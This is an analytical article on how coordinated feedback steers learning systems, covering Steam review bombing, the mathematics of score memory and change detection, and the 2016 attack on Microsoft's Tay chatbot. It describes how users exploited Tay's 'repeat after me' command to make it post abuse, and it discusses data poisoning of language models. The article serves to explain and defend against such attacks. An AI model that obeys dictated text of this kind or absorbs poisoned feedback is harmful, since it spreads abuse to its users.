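# Fast-Adapting Learners Exploited by Coordinated Feedback, from Microsoft Tay to Review Bombing

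## How systems learn from their users and how a group can steer them

Coordinated feedback consists of ratings, votes or messages that a group submits together to change the output of a system that responds to its users. Video game players have used it to lower a game's score within days. Members of one internet forum have used it to bury posts in another, and in 2016 a crowd on Twitter used it to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post abuse within a day of its launch. These systems work quite differently, but in each case new feedback changed the output quickly, which is what designers want when a product really has got better or worse.

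A learner is any system whose output changes with user feedback, from an average of star ratings to a large language model. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, but it is useful because anyone designing either system must decide how much weight to give new evidence relative to everything that came before it.

### Three kinds of learner

The simplest learner is a published score that averages ratings. On Valve's Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, reviewers either recommend a game or do not. The score is the percentage who do, and the shop turns it into a label such as "Mostly Positive" or "Mixed". On Metacritic, a website that collects reviews of games, films and music, users give marks from 0 to 10 and the site publishes the mean. Anyone with the list of ratings can recompute such a score. If the operator removes the coordinated ratings, the score returns to what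 it would have been without them.

In a vote ranking, users' votes determine the order of items. Steam's customers can vote each other's reviews up or down, and the shop gives the most helpful ones the best places, as Valve's *Read, Rate, and Discuss* explains. Unlike ratings, these votes reinforce themselves, because a review near the top gets more readers, who then cast more votes on it. Valve (2016) reported that new reviews therefore struggled to collect enough votes to rise, so shoppers often saw reviews of a version of the game that no longer existed. A group can exploit the same loop. In a September 2017 announcement, which Lahey reposted on the forum RPG Codex, Valve wrote that people who flood a game with negative reviews also upvote one another, so the score and the reviews on display shift together. The effect on the ranking may not last, because most reviews from such floods do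 not typically end up with helpful votes, according to *User Reviews*, Valve's current guide for developers.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine the words it produces. A developer can collect users' messages, or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down on the model's answers, and adjust the parameters to make the answers people liked more probable. Because the same parameters produce every answer, a rating of one answer can change the answers to quite different questions. Bad ratings are also harder to remove from a trained model than from a score, because the model doesn't store them as a list. The developer usually has to go back to an earlier copy or train again. Researchers call an attack data poisoning when it inserts chosen examples or ratings into a model's training data to change what the model learns.

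### Memory, thresholds and inertia

A learner's memory is how much weight it gives to old feedback. A lifetime average weights all feedback equally, like a cricketer's career batting average, which one bad month barely changes after fifteen seasons. A sliding window counts only feedback from a fixed recent period, like penalty points on a driving licence, which count in full until they lapse and then not at all.

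Old feedback can also fade gradually. Suppose a café owner estimates tomorrow's demand for milk by adding nine tenths of the previous estimate to one tenth of today's sales. The nine tenths is the forgetting factor, the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of old feedback at each step. The half-life is the time a piece of feedback takes to lose half its weight, which here is between six and seven days.

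Steam runs a lifetime average and a sliding window side by side. Until May 2016 it had only the "overall" score, the share of all reviews ever posted that were positive. That figure was easy to understand, but Valve had concluded that it served shoppers badly when a game had changed a lot since release, in either direction. The company therefore added a "recent" score, which covers the past 30 days. (Vote rankings can have a window too: the documentation for programmers in Valve's *User Reviews* describes sorting by helpfulness "with sliding windows".)

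A hypothetical game shows how far the two scores can diverge. It has 300,000 reviews and gains 40 more each day, and 80% of both old and new reviews are positive. Over one weekend, 600 people coordinate to post negative reviews. The recent score falls from 80% (960 positive reviews out of 1,200) to 53% (960 out of 1,800), while the overall score falls from 80% to 79.8%. Displacement is the gap between the output under attack and what it would have been without the attack. Here it is 27 points for the recent score and 0.2 points for the overall score. A month later, the 600 reviews leave the window and the recent score jumps back, even though no one has changed their opinion of the game.

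Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2026 to *Dead by Daylight*, a horror game by the studio Behaviour Interactive. On 30 October the studio gave all the game's paid extras to a streamer who had made homophobic remarks, and it answered the complaints with a taunt. By 3 November, according to 吳 (2026), in *黎明死線DLC爭議引發評論轟炸 揭示Steam社群力量*, negative reviews had lowered the game's recent-review label from "Mostly Positive" to "Mixed". The overall score barely changed. Chen reported it as 78% positive from 377,122 reviews on 10 October, in *Dead by Daylight Devs Revisit the Game's Origins, 10 Years On* (2026), and 78% from 378,078 on 3 November, in *Dead by Daylight Devs Apologize Over TheBurntPeanut Stream* (2026). These are rounded figures from a minor gaming site, but even if all 956 additional reviews had been negative, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.2 of a point.

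Besides memory, a learner can have an update threshold, which is the amount, duration or spread of evidence it requires before its output changes. A thermostat has one if it leaves the heating off until the room is a full degree too cold. Steam has several. A game needs 10 reviews to show an overall score. To show a recent score, it must have been on sale for 45 days and have enough reviews from the past 30. In August 2025 Valve added separate scores for each language. PC Gamer's *Steam launches language specific review scores* reports that these require more than 2,000 reviews in total and at least 200 in the language concerned. Valve also tells developers that reviews don't affect how prominently its algorithms show a game unless the score falls below 40%, at which point the shop becomes less likely to feature it.

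Inertia is a system's resistance to new feedback, which comes from long memory, high thresholds or delay. A full bathtub has more inertia than a pot of tea, so a cup of cold water changes its temperature much less. Responsiveness is how soon the output reflects a real change in quality or opinion. Designers usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

A lifetime average protects games with many reviews much better than games with few. The 600 reviewers who lowered the invented game's score by a fifth of a point would take a game with only 500 reviews from 80% to 36%, below the level at which Steam's algorithms start to count the score against it. Such a game may then stay there, because a lifetime average slows a score's recovery as well as its fall. PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts* reported a similar objection in 2017, when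 Valve responded to the problem by showing shoppers a chart of reviews over time. Megan Fox, the developer of *Spartan Fist*, argued that a score recovers only if the game keeps selling, which is a bad assumption for an older title.

### How a few hundred people outweigh a large public

People choose for themselves whether to rate something online, and those with strong feelings are more likely to do so than those with mild ones. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo point out in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* that platforms have almost no control over who rates. They also note that online ratings tend to form a J-shape, with many top marks, fewer at the bottom and very few in between, whereas ratings in controlled trials form a bell curve. This self-selection skews scores, but ordinarily in much the same way from day to day, so a shopper can still learn something from a change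 in a score.

An organised group removes that steadiness. The 600 protesters in the invented game might be a tiny fraction of its players, but they only have to outnumber the people who happen to write reviews that weekend. At 40 reviews a day there are 80 of those people, so the protesters outnumber them by more than seven to one.

A coordinated group can shift a score even more easily when reviews are divided into smaller pools. Valve said it introduced separate review scores for each language because players in different languages can have different experiences of the same game, which a single score hides (GamingOnLinux, *Valve announce language specific user review scores for Steam games*, 2025). A poor translation is one example. But if a language has 200 reviews and 80% are positive, 50 people who coordinate to post negative reviews can lower the score to 64%. The 200-review minimum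 for a language score is a compromise between representing a small group of customers and preventing an even smaller group from distorting the score.

In review bombing, many people post reviews in a short time to change an item's score, usually to lower it. In brigading, members of one online community arrive together to vote or comment in another. Neither term implies fake accounts. Sock puppets are false accounts, many of which can be run by one person, and astroturfing is when a business pays for praise or poses as its own satisfied customers. Valve forbids reviewers to use several accounts or accept payment, but it defines a review bomb as a large number of players using reviews to voice unhappiness, lower a score and provoke a response. Each of those players may be a genuine customer with one account and a sincere grievance.

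The evidence so far suggests that real people do most review bombing. Cantone and colleagues examined the Metacritic reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*, which drew hostile reviewers and then a wave of defenders in 2020. Among 51,120 reviews in English, they found 1,722 that looked very suspicious, under 4%. Their cues were crude (usernames made only of digits, near-identical names or texts, repeated words), so a careful forger would have escaped them and the true share could be higher. About 79% of the accounts had never reviewed anything else on the site, but this was true of attackers and defenders alike, so it doesn't by itself suggest that the attackers were fake. On Steam, Ribeiro (2026), in *Defusing the Bomb*, studied 89 incidents identified by Valve's moderation and found that established, highly engaged users drove most of them.

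The difference between newcomers on Metacritic and regulars on Steam is probably due partly to the rules on who can review. Metacritic let anyone who registered post a user review, whereas Steam counts a review towards the score only if the account bought the game there and has played it. Requiring a purchase makes sock puppets expensive but doesn't stop customers from organising, and the recent score of *Dead by Daylight* fell while the requirement was in force.

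### Protest or real change?

If the accounts are genuine, an operator has to judge the feedback by its cause, which is hard to infer from the numbers. An early case was *Spore*, a game that Electronic Arts released in September 2008 with copy protection limiting each copy to three activations. In *Spore losing the DRM Fight*, Benenson (2008) counted 14 one-star reviews on Amazon on 7 September. Two days later, Consumerist's *Backlash* (2008) counted 1,494, although Wei's *The Amazon users' verdict on Spore* noted that critics had given the game an average of 86 out of 100. Den of Geek's *Has Spore been destroyed by its own DRM?* attributed much of the backlash to forum posts that sent people to Amazon. Yet the restriction was real, and the Los Angeles Times' *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* (2008) reported that Electronic Arts apologised and loosened it within the month.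 Benenson had asked at the outset whether this was a concerted campaign or a disorganised reaction by consumers, and either would have produced the same one-star reviews.

From 23 to 29 October 2026, only 27% of new Steam reviews of VRChat, a virtual world where people meet as animated characters, were positive, against a usual 71%, according to *VRChat*, a page on the independent tracker afterpatch. The sharpest fall followed a software release on 28 October, and reviewers complained about how the company runs the platform, including one who objected to its decision not to disclose which worlds are AI-generated. Reviews of *Dead by Daylight* slumped a few days later over a gift and a rude reply, for which the studio apologised, as VGC's *Dead by Daylight studio apologises for gifting offensive streamer DLC* (2026) reported. Daily counts of positive and negative reviews would not be enough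 to tell which slump followed a change to the product, or whether VRChat's users had organised.

Valve's software flags unusual review activity and staff then look into the reason, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*. For *Dead by Daylight*, Valve left the reviews of 1 to 6 November out of the score, and by 9 November the label for recent reviews was back at "Mostly Positive" (Z0RN, 2026, *Dead by Daylight*). Reading the reviews helps, but some doubt remains. Ribeiro trained a program to detect review bombing from the text, the timing and the reviewers' behaviour, and it scored 0.67 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. People also disagree about which complaints are relevant. Valve's procedure treats complaints about copy protection as off-topic, so it could have discounted the *Spore* protest, which concerned a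 restriction on every copy sold.

Lengthening a learner's memory avoids these judgements but makes it slower to adapt. With a window of 90 days instead of 30, the invented game's recent score would have fallen to 69% after its bad weekend, not to 53%. But if an update had ruined the game that weekend, favourable reviews of the old version would have kept inflating the recent score for three months.

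## What theory says about memory, thresholds and a burst of feedback

Tripling the window to 90 days cut the invented game's displacement from 27 points to 11, but it also kept the 600 hostile reviews in the score for three times as long. If one point of displacement for one day is a point-day, the score was off by a total of 800 point-days with the short window and about 1,030 with the long one, so the longer window was slightly worse by that measure. A little algebra shows why, and when an operator should still prefer the longer window.

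### A burst in an exponential average

The café owner's milk estimate is an exponential average, the easiest kind of memory to analyse. Write x_t for the average of the ratings that arrive on day t, m_t for the published score and λ for the forgetting factor. Each day the score becomes

m_t = λ m_(t−1) + (1 − λ) x_t

Suppose honest ratings have the same mean every day. Then a group starts supplying a share f of each day's ratings and keeps it up for T days. Its ratings lie a distance D below the honest mean, so each day's average drops by fD. After the first day the score is too low by (1 − λ)fD. On the second day a fraction λ of that displacement is still there, and a further (1 − λ)fD comes on top. After k days the displacement is fD(1 − λ^k), so it is largest on the last day of the attack:

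peak displacement = fD(1 − λ^T)

From then on only honest ratings arrive, and the displacement shrinks by the factor λ each day.

A λ close to 1 keeps the peak low but makes the decay slow, and the two effects cancel exactly in the total distortion, which is the drop in score summed over all days. A single day's hostile ratings lower the score by (1 − λ)fD on the day they arrive, by λ(1 − λ)fD the next day, by λ²(1 − λ)fD the day after, and so on. Since 1 + λ + λ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − λ), these reductions add up to fD, and T days of hostile ratings produce a total of fDT, whatever the value of λ.

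The same goes for any rule that weights each day's average only by its age, with weights that sum to one, such as a sliding window of daily averages. Steam's window differs slightly because it pools all the reviews in the period, so a busy day counts for more than a quiet one. In a pool, each extra hostile review moves the score a little less than the one before, and this saturation is stronger when the pool is small. That is why the 30-day window came out at 800 point-days and the 90-day window at 1,030.

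If a score is 90% positive and nine out of ten incoming reviews are hostile during a ten-day attack, then f = 0.9, D = 0.9 and fD = 0.81. The share of positive reviews on each day falls from 90% to 9%. Holding the displacement to 5 points requires 1 − λ^10 to be no more than 0.05/0.81, so λ must be at least about 0.9937, which is a half-life of at least about 109 days.

A long half-life also slows the average's response when the product really changes. In k days the average covers a fraction 1 − λ^k of the distance to the new level. This is the same formula as for an attack, because a ten-day attack is arithmetically a real change that reverses after ten days. Covering 90% of the distance takes 3.3 half-lives, or about a year with a half-life of 109 days.

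| Half-life | Peak displacement | Days more than 5 points off | Days to register 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 51 points | 33 | 23 |
| 30 days | 17 points | 60 | 100 |
| 60 days | 9 points | 54 | 199 |
| 109 days | 5 points | 0 | 362 |

The total is 810 point-days in every row. Lengthening the half-life from a week to a month cuts the peak by two thirds, but the score is noticeably wrong for nearly twice as long (third column). A designer who adds a moderate amount of inertia can therefore end up with an error that is still substantial and lasts longer.

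Whether a small, long drop in the score is better than a large, short one therefore depends on how the harm grows with the size of the drop. If the harm starts at a threshold, long memory can prevent it altogether. The fastest average in the table would take the game from 90% to 39%, just under the 40% at which the score begins to count against it in Steam's algorithms, whereas the slowest would leave it at 85%. Where items compete in a close ranking, long memory can do more harm, because an item may lose more places from a two-point drop lasting several months than from a fifty-point drop lasting a fortnight.

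Long memory also gives the operator more time to detect an attack before much of the harm is done. Suppose the operator identifies the hostile reviews on the day the attack ends and deletes them. By then the average with a seven-day half-life has already accumulated about 320 of its 810 point-days, and the one with a 109-day half-life only 28. Slow learning therefore reduces total harm if the operator deletes the reviews promptly, but not if they are never deleted.

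### Why a lifetime average never quite recovers

A lifetime average of daily scores follows the same recursion, except that the forgetting factor on day t is 1 − 1/t. This factor approaches 1 as the item ages, so the learner adapts more and more slowly, even though nobody chose to slow it down.

After a burst of T days the displacement is fDT/t, where t is the number of days since launch. If the ten-day attack above ends on day 1,000, the score is 0.8 points too low, which hardly anyone would notice. But half of that error remains on day 2,000 and a quarter on day 4,000, because this average loses a smaller fraction of its displacement each day, whereas an exponential average loses a constant fraction. The cumulative displacement also grows without limit, because the sum of 1/t does. Each doubling of the item's age adds another 560 point-days, and by about day 2,700 the total has passed 810,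 the limit for every exponential average.

A larger hypothetical game has 200,000 lifetime reviews, including 3,000 from the last 30 days, and 90% are positive in both groups. A campaign then adds 10,000 negative reviews over a weekend. A shopper would now see a 30-day score of about 21% (2,700 positive out of 13,000) and a lifetime score of about 86% (180,000 out of 210,000). Someone concerned only about attacks would therefore publish the lifetime score.

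Suppose instead that nobody attacks, but an update ruins the game, and from then on only 40% of its 100 daily reviews are positive. The 30-day score falls to 40% within a month, while the lifetime score is still about 82% after a year. The lifetime score takes five and a half years to move halfway to 40%, and 49 years to move nine tenths of the way. After six months it has fallen about as far as it did in the weekend campaign, so a shopper who sees 86% can't tell whether the game got worse or was attacked.

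Economists have tried to improve on the plain mean. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) constructed an adjusted average for restaurants on Yelp. It accounts for changes in quality over time, differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy, and the influence of earlier reviews on reviewers.

### Memory counted in days or in votes

So far we have measured the learner's memory in days, but it can also be measured in votes, and designers use both. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes reputation systems that weight an evaluation by its date, and others that weight the i-th of N evaluations by λ^(N−i), so that an old evaluation fades only as new ones arrive. The choice may not matter much for predicting ratings when there is no burst of feedback, since *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) found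 that tuning the weights by either arrival order or time stamp could improve accuracy.

Whether a score's memory is measured in days or in votes matters a great deal during a flood, because attackers can make votes arrive faster but can't make time pass faster. Suppose the score counts the last 3,000 reviews, which is normally a month's worth for the larger game. The weekend's 10,000 hostile reviews push out practically every older one, and the score falls to nearly 0%, compared with 21% under the 30-day window. An exponential average that updates with each vote is about as vulnerable. If its half-life is 2,000 votes, normally twenty days' worth, the campaign fits five half-lives into a weekend and moves the score 97% of the way to zero.

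A window of the last 3,000 votes does have one advantage, though, because hostile votes also push out earlier hostile votes. Honest reviews then refill the window at 100 a day, so the score is back at 45% after 15 days and has recovered after 30. With a 30-day window, the score stays at 21% for the whole month and then jumps.

Averaging the daily scores, so that each day counts equally regardless of how many reviews it gets, protects much better against a burst. Two days of overwhelmingly hostile reviews in thirty lower the larger game's score by only about 6 points, and another 100,000 hostile reviews that weekend would barely lower it further. The rule protects less well against a slow campaign. If the same 10,000 reviewers post 100 reviews a day for 100 days, they write half of each day's reviews, and the score is 45% after the first month. A small group can also move the score by posting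 on quiet days, because a day with three reviews counts as much as a day with three thousand.

### Update thresholds

An averaging rule responds a little to every daily score. An update threshold prevents this by ignoring changes that are too small or too brief. A simple version keeps the published score fixed until the daily score has been more than 10 points away from it for m days in a row, then moves it to the new level in one step.

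A burst shorter than m days then has no effect, and a real change shows up m days late. Setting m to 11 blocks the ten-day attack completely and delays real news by 11 days, whereas the slow exponential average let 5 points through and took a year to catch up with real news.

That trade-off depends on the attackers giving up on day ten. A group that knows or works out the rule can continue for one more day and move the score by the full amount at once. Under slow averaging, an eleventh day would have moved it about half a point. The threshold sets how many days of sustained effort are needed to move the score, so whether it deters anyone depends on how long a campaign can keep its members interested.

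The delay of m days is also a minimum. Suppose a small game gets five reviews a day and its true quality has fallen from 90% to 40% positive. On about one day in eleven, at least four of the five reviewers will still like it, and the count will start again. These restarts raise the average delay from 11 days to about 20. Someone who wants to keep an undeserved score can also restart the count deliberately. For the larger game, once it has been ruined, about 200 favourable reviews every eleventh day would hold the published figure at 90% indefinitely.

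Drift detectors are programs that signal when a learning system's incoming data have changed, and some use two thresholds. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe this design in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. Crossing the lower threshold triggers a warning, and the system starts training a replacement model on recent data in the background. The system switches to the replacement only when the higher threshold is crossed. This shortens the delay after a real change because the new model is ready by then.

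### Means, medians and trimmed means

The analysis so far has used a mean, in which every hostile rating has some effect. Statisticians measure resistance to bad data by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the result as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single value can do this if it is extreme enough. A scale from 0 to 10 rules out such extreme values, but the mean still shifts in proportion to the hostile share. A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the ratings at each end before averaging, and its breakdown point is that fraction. The median, the middle rating when all are in order, has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for a sensible measure of the centre.

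An item has 100 honest marks: 40 tens, 30 nines, 20 eights and 10 fives. The mean is 8.8 and the median is 9. If 60 attackers then give zeros, the mean falls to 5.5 but the median only to 8. A mean that trims 20% from each end falls from 9.2 to 5.8, scarcely better than the plain mean. The attackers' marks are 37.5% of the total, and trimming removes only about half of them. The median resists the attack far better than the mean until the zeros approach half of all marks, but then it drops abruptly. It is 5, the lowest honest mark, with 99 zeros and 0 with 101.

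Neither remedy suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings like Steam's. The median of such votes is the majority's verdict, so it is the same for a game that 51% of reviewers like as for one that 99% like. Trimming amplifies an attack when the positive share is in the middle of the range. If hostile votes lower that share from 70% to 40%, a mean trimmed by 20% at each end falls from 83% to 33%, a drop of 50 points instead of 30.

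The more serious problem is that hostile reviews in a burst often outnumber honest ones. The weekend campaign against the larger game supplied 77% of that game's reviews for the month, well above any breakdown point.

A median can still help if the operator takes it over daily scores. The median of the last 30 daily scores barely moves during a ten-day attack, however many reviews arrive, because the attack doesn't affect the other twenty scores. A real change shifts the median after 16 days, but so does a campaign that lasts that long. This is a less brittle form of update threshold, since a single unusual day no longer restarts the count.

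### Detecting a change, and failing to explain it

The choice of m looks arbitrary, but the theory of change detection covers how to make such choices well. It studies how soon an observer can tell that a stream of data has changed, for a given tolerable rate of false alarms. Its standard tool is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation, the procedure computes how many times more likely that observation would be after the change than before, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the total drops below zero, it resets to zero. When the total reaches a threshold b, the procedure raises an alarm.

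Raising the threshold b reduces false alarms but lengthens detection delays. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated random data whose mean moved by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a shift too small to see on a plot. With b = 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 more observations. With b = 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

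In 1971, Gary Lorden gave the problem its classic form, which is to minimise the worst-case expected delay for a fixed average time between false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first proof that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare. That delay is approximately |log α|/K, where α is the rate of false alarms and K is the average evidence in one observation after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

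For the larger game these formulas give surprisingly short delays. If the true share of positive reviews falls from 90% to 40%, each review carries 0.75 units of evidence on average. With one false alarm allowed per million reviews, or one in 27 years at 100 reviews a day, the expected delay is about 18 reviews, or a few hours. Eight negative reviews in a row would set off this alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only three reviews to the expected delay. A change as large as a review bomb is therefore easy to notice, but subtle changes take much longer. A fall from 90% to 88% needs some 6,600 reviews, or 66 days.

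However, the procedure detects only that scores have changed, not why. Suppose honest opinion stays at 90% positive and attackers add 125 negative reviews to the 100 honest ones each day. The combined stream is then 40% positive, the same as for the ruined game. If the two streams have the same statistical distribution, any rule that uses only the scores will behave the same way on both, so no choice of λ, m or b can make it ignore the attack without also ignoring the real change. The number of reviews per day might help distinguish the two, though a bad update also attracts more reviewers.

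Engineers face a milder form of the problem in machinery. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) describes a way to detect a failing motor bearing from its vibrations without raising an alarm when the motor merely goes from idle to active. The method works, but it has to look back over more data the more the two kinds of change resemble each other, and over an infinite amount if they look identical.

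An attacker who controls only part of the data can still hide a real change or fake one. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) demonstrated both on air-pollution readings from Beijing. An existing robust method found two changes in the original data. After Li and Yu planted corrupted readings, that method found only the fake change and missed the original two. Their own algorithm found the original two in both versions of the data.

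They also proved that if an attacker controls a share ε of the data, no method can reliably locate a change smaller than roughly √ε standard deviations of the honest data, however long the record. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to data that arrive one at a time. Changes below a critical size, which depends on ε, cannot be detected reliably. For moderate changes above that size, the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the change, and ε no longer appears in the formula. A little contamination therefore has little effect on the delay until it raises the critical size above the size of the change, which then can't be detected reliably.

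Both results assume that the attacker controls less than half of the data, and Korycki and Krawczyk likewise expect attacks to make up a small portion of a stream. These assumptions are reasonable for someone slipping bad examples into a company's training data, but much less so for a review bomb, which works by outnumbering everyone else for a few days. Korycki and Krawczyk do take a promising approach, building a detector that learns the content of the incoming data instead of tracking a simple statistic. They point out that a learner that treats everything unfamiliar as corrupt is robust but can never adapt.

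One branch of research on bandit algorithms avoids the dilemma by assuming that quality never changes. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns only from the one it picks, as when a site decides which restaurant to recommend. In the model of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, and an adversary may alter the rewards by at most C in total, counting the largest alteration in each round. Standard methods drop options that do poorly in a short trial, so a few corrupted rounds at the start can permanently eliminate the best one. The paper's algorithm instead runs several learners in parallel. A fast one makes a provisional choice, which slower ones can overrule because they sample fewer rounds and so take in less of the corruption. The algorithm's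 losses grow in proportion to C, which it need not know in advance. Lykouris and colleagues proved that no algorithm that does nearly as well as possible without an attack can avoid such growth. Their bound multiplies C by a term that depends on the length of the run, while the later bound that is now the benchmark only adds C, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). But *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) explains that C measures departures from a fixed state of affairs, whereas a lasting change in quality needs a different kind of budget. If an update permanently ruined a game, every later round would add to the total departure, which would eventually exceed any fixed C.

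### What resistance costs honest raters

If an operator can't settle the matter from the scores alone, they can look at who gave them. A rater whose past ratings proved accurate deserves more trust than a new account. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, worked out how much useful information such caution must discard.

Their setting is a recommender that predicts how much a target will like each item. The target is one user, or a group that receives identical recommendations. Raters arrive one after another, and each rating shifts the prediction. If the target later rates the item too, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to the target's rating or further from it. Damage is the increase in the recommender's error. The measure is "myopic", meaning that it counts only the immediate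 change after a rating and ignores any effect on how the system treats later ratings. An attacker may create up to n false identities, and they assume nothing about the number of honest raters.

A recommender is (n, c)-robust if no attacker with at most n identities can cause more than c of this immediate damage, summed over all items. Any (n, c)-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) or more from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Until a rater has a long record, the system cannot tell with high probability whether they are informed or guessing, so if it limits the influence of guessers, it must also limit the influence of informed newcomers.

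The bound is about as tight as it could be, because an algorithm exists that comes within a constant factor of it. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise how their Influence Limiter works. Every new account starts with an allowance of c/n, the most harm it can do. Each time one of its ratings improves a prediction the allowance grows, and each time one makes a prediction worse it shrinks. With n accounts the total damage can't exceed c, and the information lost from an honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). (The guarantee also needs some mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategies.)

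Because the loss grows logarithmically, with c fixed at 1, guarding against a million false identities loses only about twice as much information from each honest rater as guarding against a thousand. But the loss never levels off, so no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited identities, because it would have to discard all the information it receives.

The loss is also a total over all the items a person rates, so someone who rates hundreds of items incurs it early and afterwards has nearly full influence, while someone who reviews only one game, whether to praise or condemn it, may never get past it. Most of the people who rated *The Last of Us Part II* on Metacritic were in the second group, defenders as well as attackers. An influence limit would have muted nearly all of them, including any who had played the game and just wanted to give their opinion.

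## The case record of Microsoft's Tay

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put online on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after trolls got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. It has become the textbook example of a crowd corrupting an AI system that learns from its users. The crowd certainly made Tay post abuse, but it is much less certain that Tay learned any of it. If it didn't, slower learning would not have protected it.

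### Sixteen hours online

Tay imitated the online speech of a 19-year-old American woman for an audience of Americans aged 18 to 24. It chatted on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's stated aim was research on "conversational understanding", according to a Wired report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that the training text included material by professional comedians. Part of Tay's tagline was "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets", according to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016).

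Russell Thomas pieced together the most detailed chronology of the attack from forum posts and tweets, and published it on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking anyone they consider mainstream. For nearly six hours they baited Tay more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Many of its replies amused them, but Thomas saw no evidence that they had changed Tay.

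At about 16:50 a Twitter user accidentally discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me" in a message sent to it. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with a working example. Thomas doesn't give a time zone for these posts. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off just past midnight, so people could use the command for about seven hours if both sources use the same time zone, or about four if Thomas's times are Pacific and The Verge's are Eastern.

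By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, an average of 100 a minute. Microsoft's staff seem to have tried to steer it while still running it. Users made a sustained effort to win Tay's support for Gamergate, an online movement notorious for harassing women in the games industry, and Tay told one of them "i think i do". Later it answered questions on the subject with almost identical statements that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Tay's editorial staff had stepped in. Microsoft had also prepared answers on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions one about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

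Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets. On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, published an apology and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted a few tweets about drugs, then got stuck in a loop of repetitive messages that reached more than 200,000 followers (Ethics Unwrapped, *AI & Trust*). Microsoft took it offline again. That December, the company launched a successor, Zo, which cut off conversations about politics and religion.

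### What Microsoft confirmed

Within two days of the shutdown, Microsoft had issued three explanations that don't quite agree. On Thursday it told Business Insider, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which implies that learning had produced the abuse. In another statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That could mean either teaching Tay to be abusive or dictating abuse for it to repeat. On Friday, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

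Lee never identified the vulnerability, as The Washington Post noted at the time, but a specific vulnerability sounds more like a command than gradual learning. He confirmed that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot before the launch, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing that Tay could be exploited.

He also wrote that Microsoft had expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it. That statement is equally compatible with live learning and with a plan to collect conversations and retrain Tay some weeks later. If Microsoft planned to retrain Tay later, nothing that users wrote on 23 March could have changed its replies to other people that day. Microsoft has never published a description of Tay's architecture or disclosed whether or how often Tay updated, or where the "repeat after me" command came from.

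### Did Tay learn the abuse or repeat it?

Thomas originally argued in his post that the command had poisoned Tay. He thought dictated text entered Tay's language system and could be reused, so Tay grew more abusive the longer the trolls talked to it. He soon withdrew this claim in an update, after searching and finding no evidence that dictated text ever resurfaced. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated each text once, on request, and the trolls then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

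Reporters who looked through the tweets also found a lot of copying. The Verge concluded that many of the nastiest tweets simply copied users, and The Washington Post reached a similar conclusion about many of the "really bad" ones. IFLScience rejected the idea that Tay had read racist texts and come to believe them. Screenshots are poor evidence that Tay did more than copy, because they may leave out the request that produced the tweet. Thomas suspected that some of the screenshots in the press had come from the trolls, and Microsoft was deleting the original tweets.

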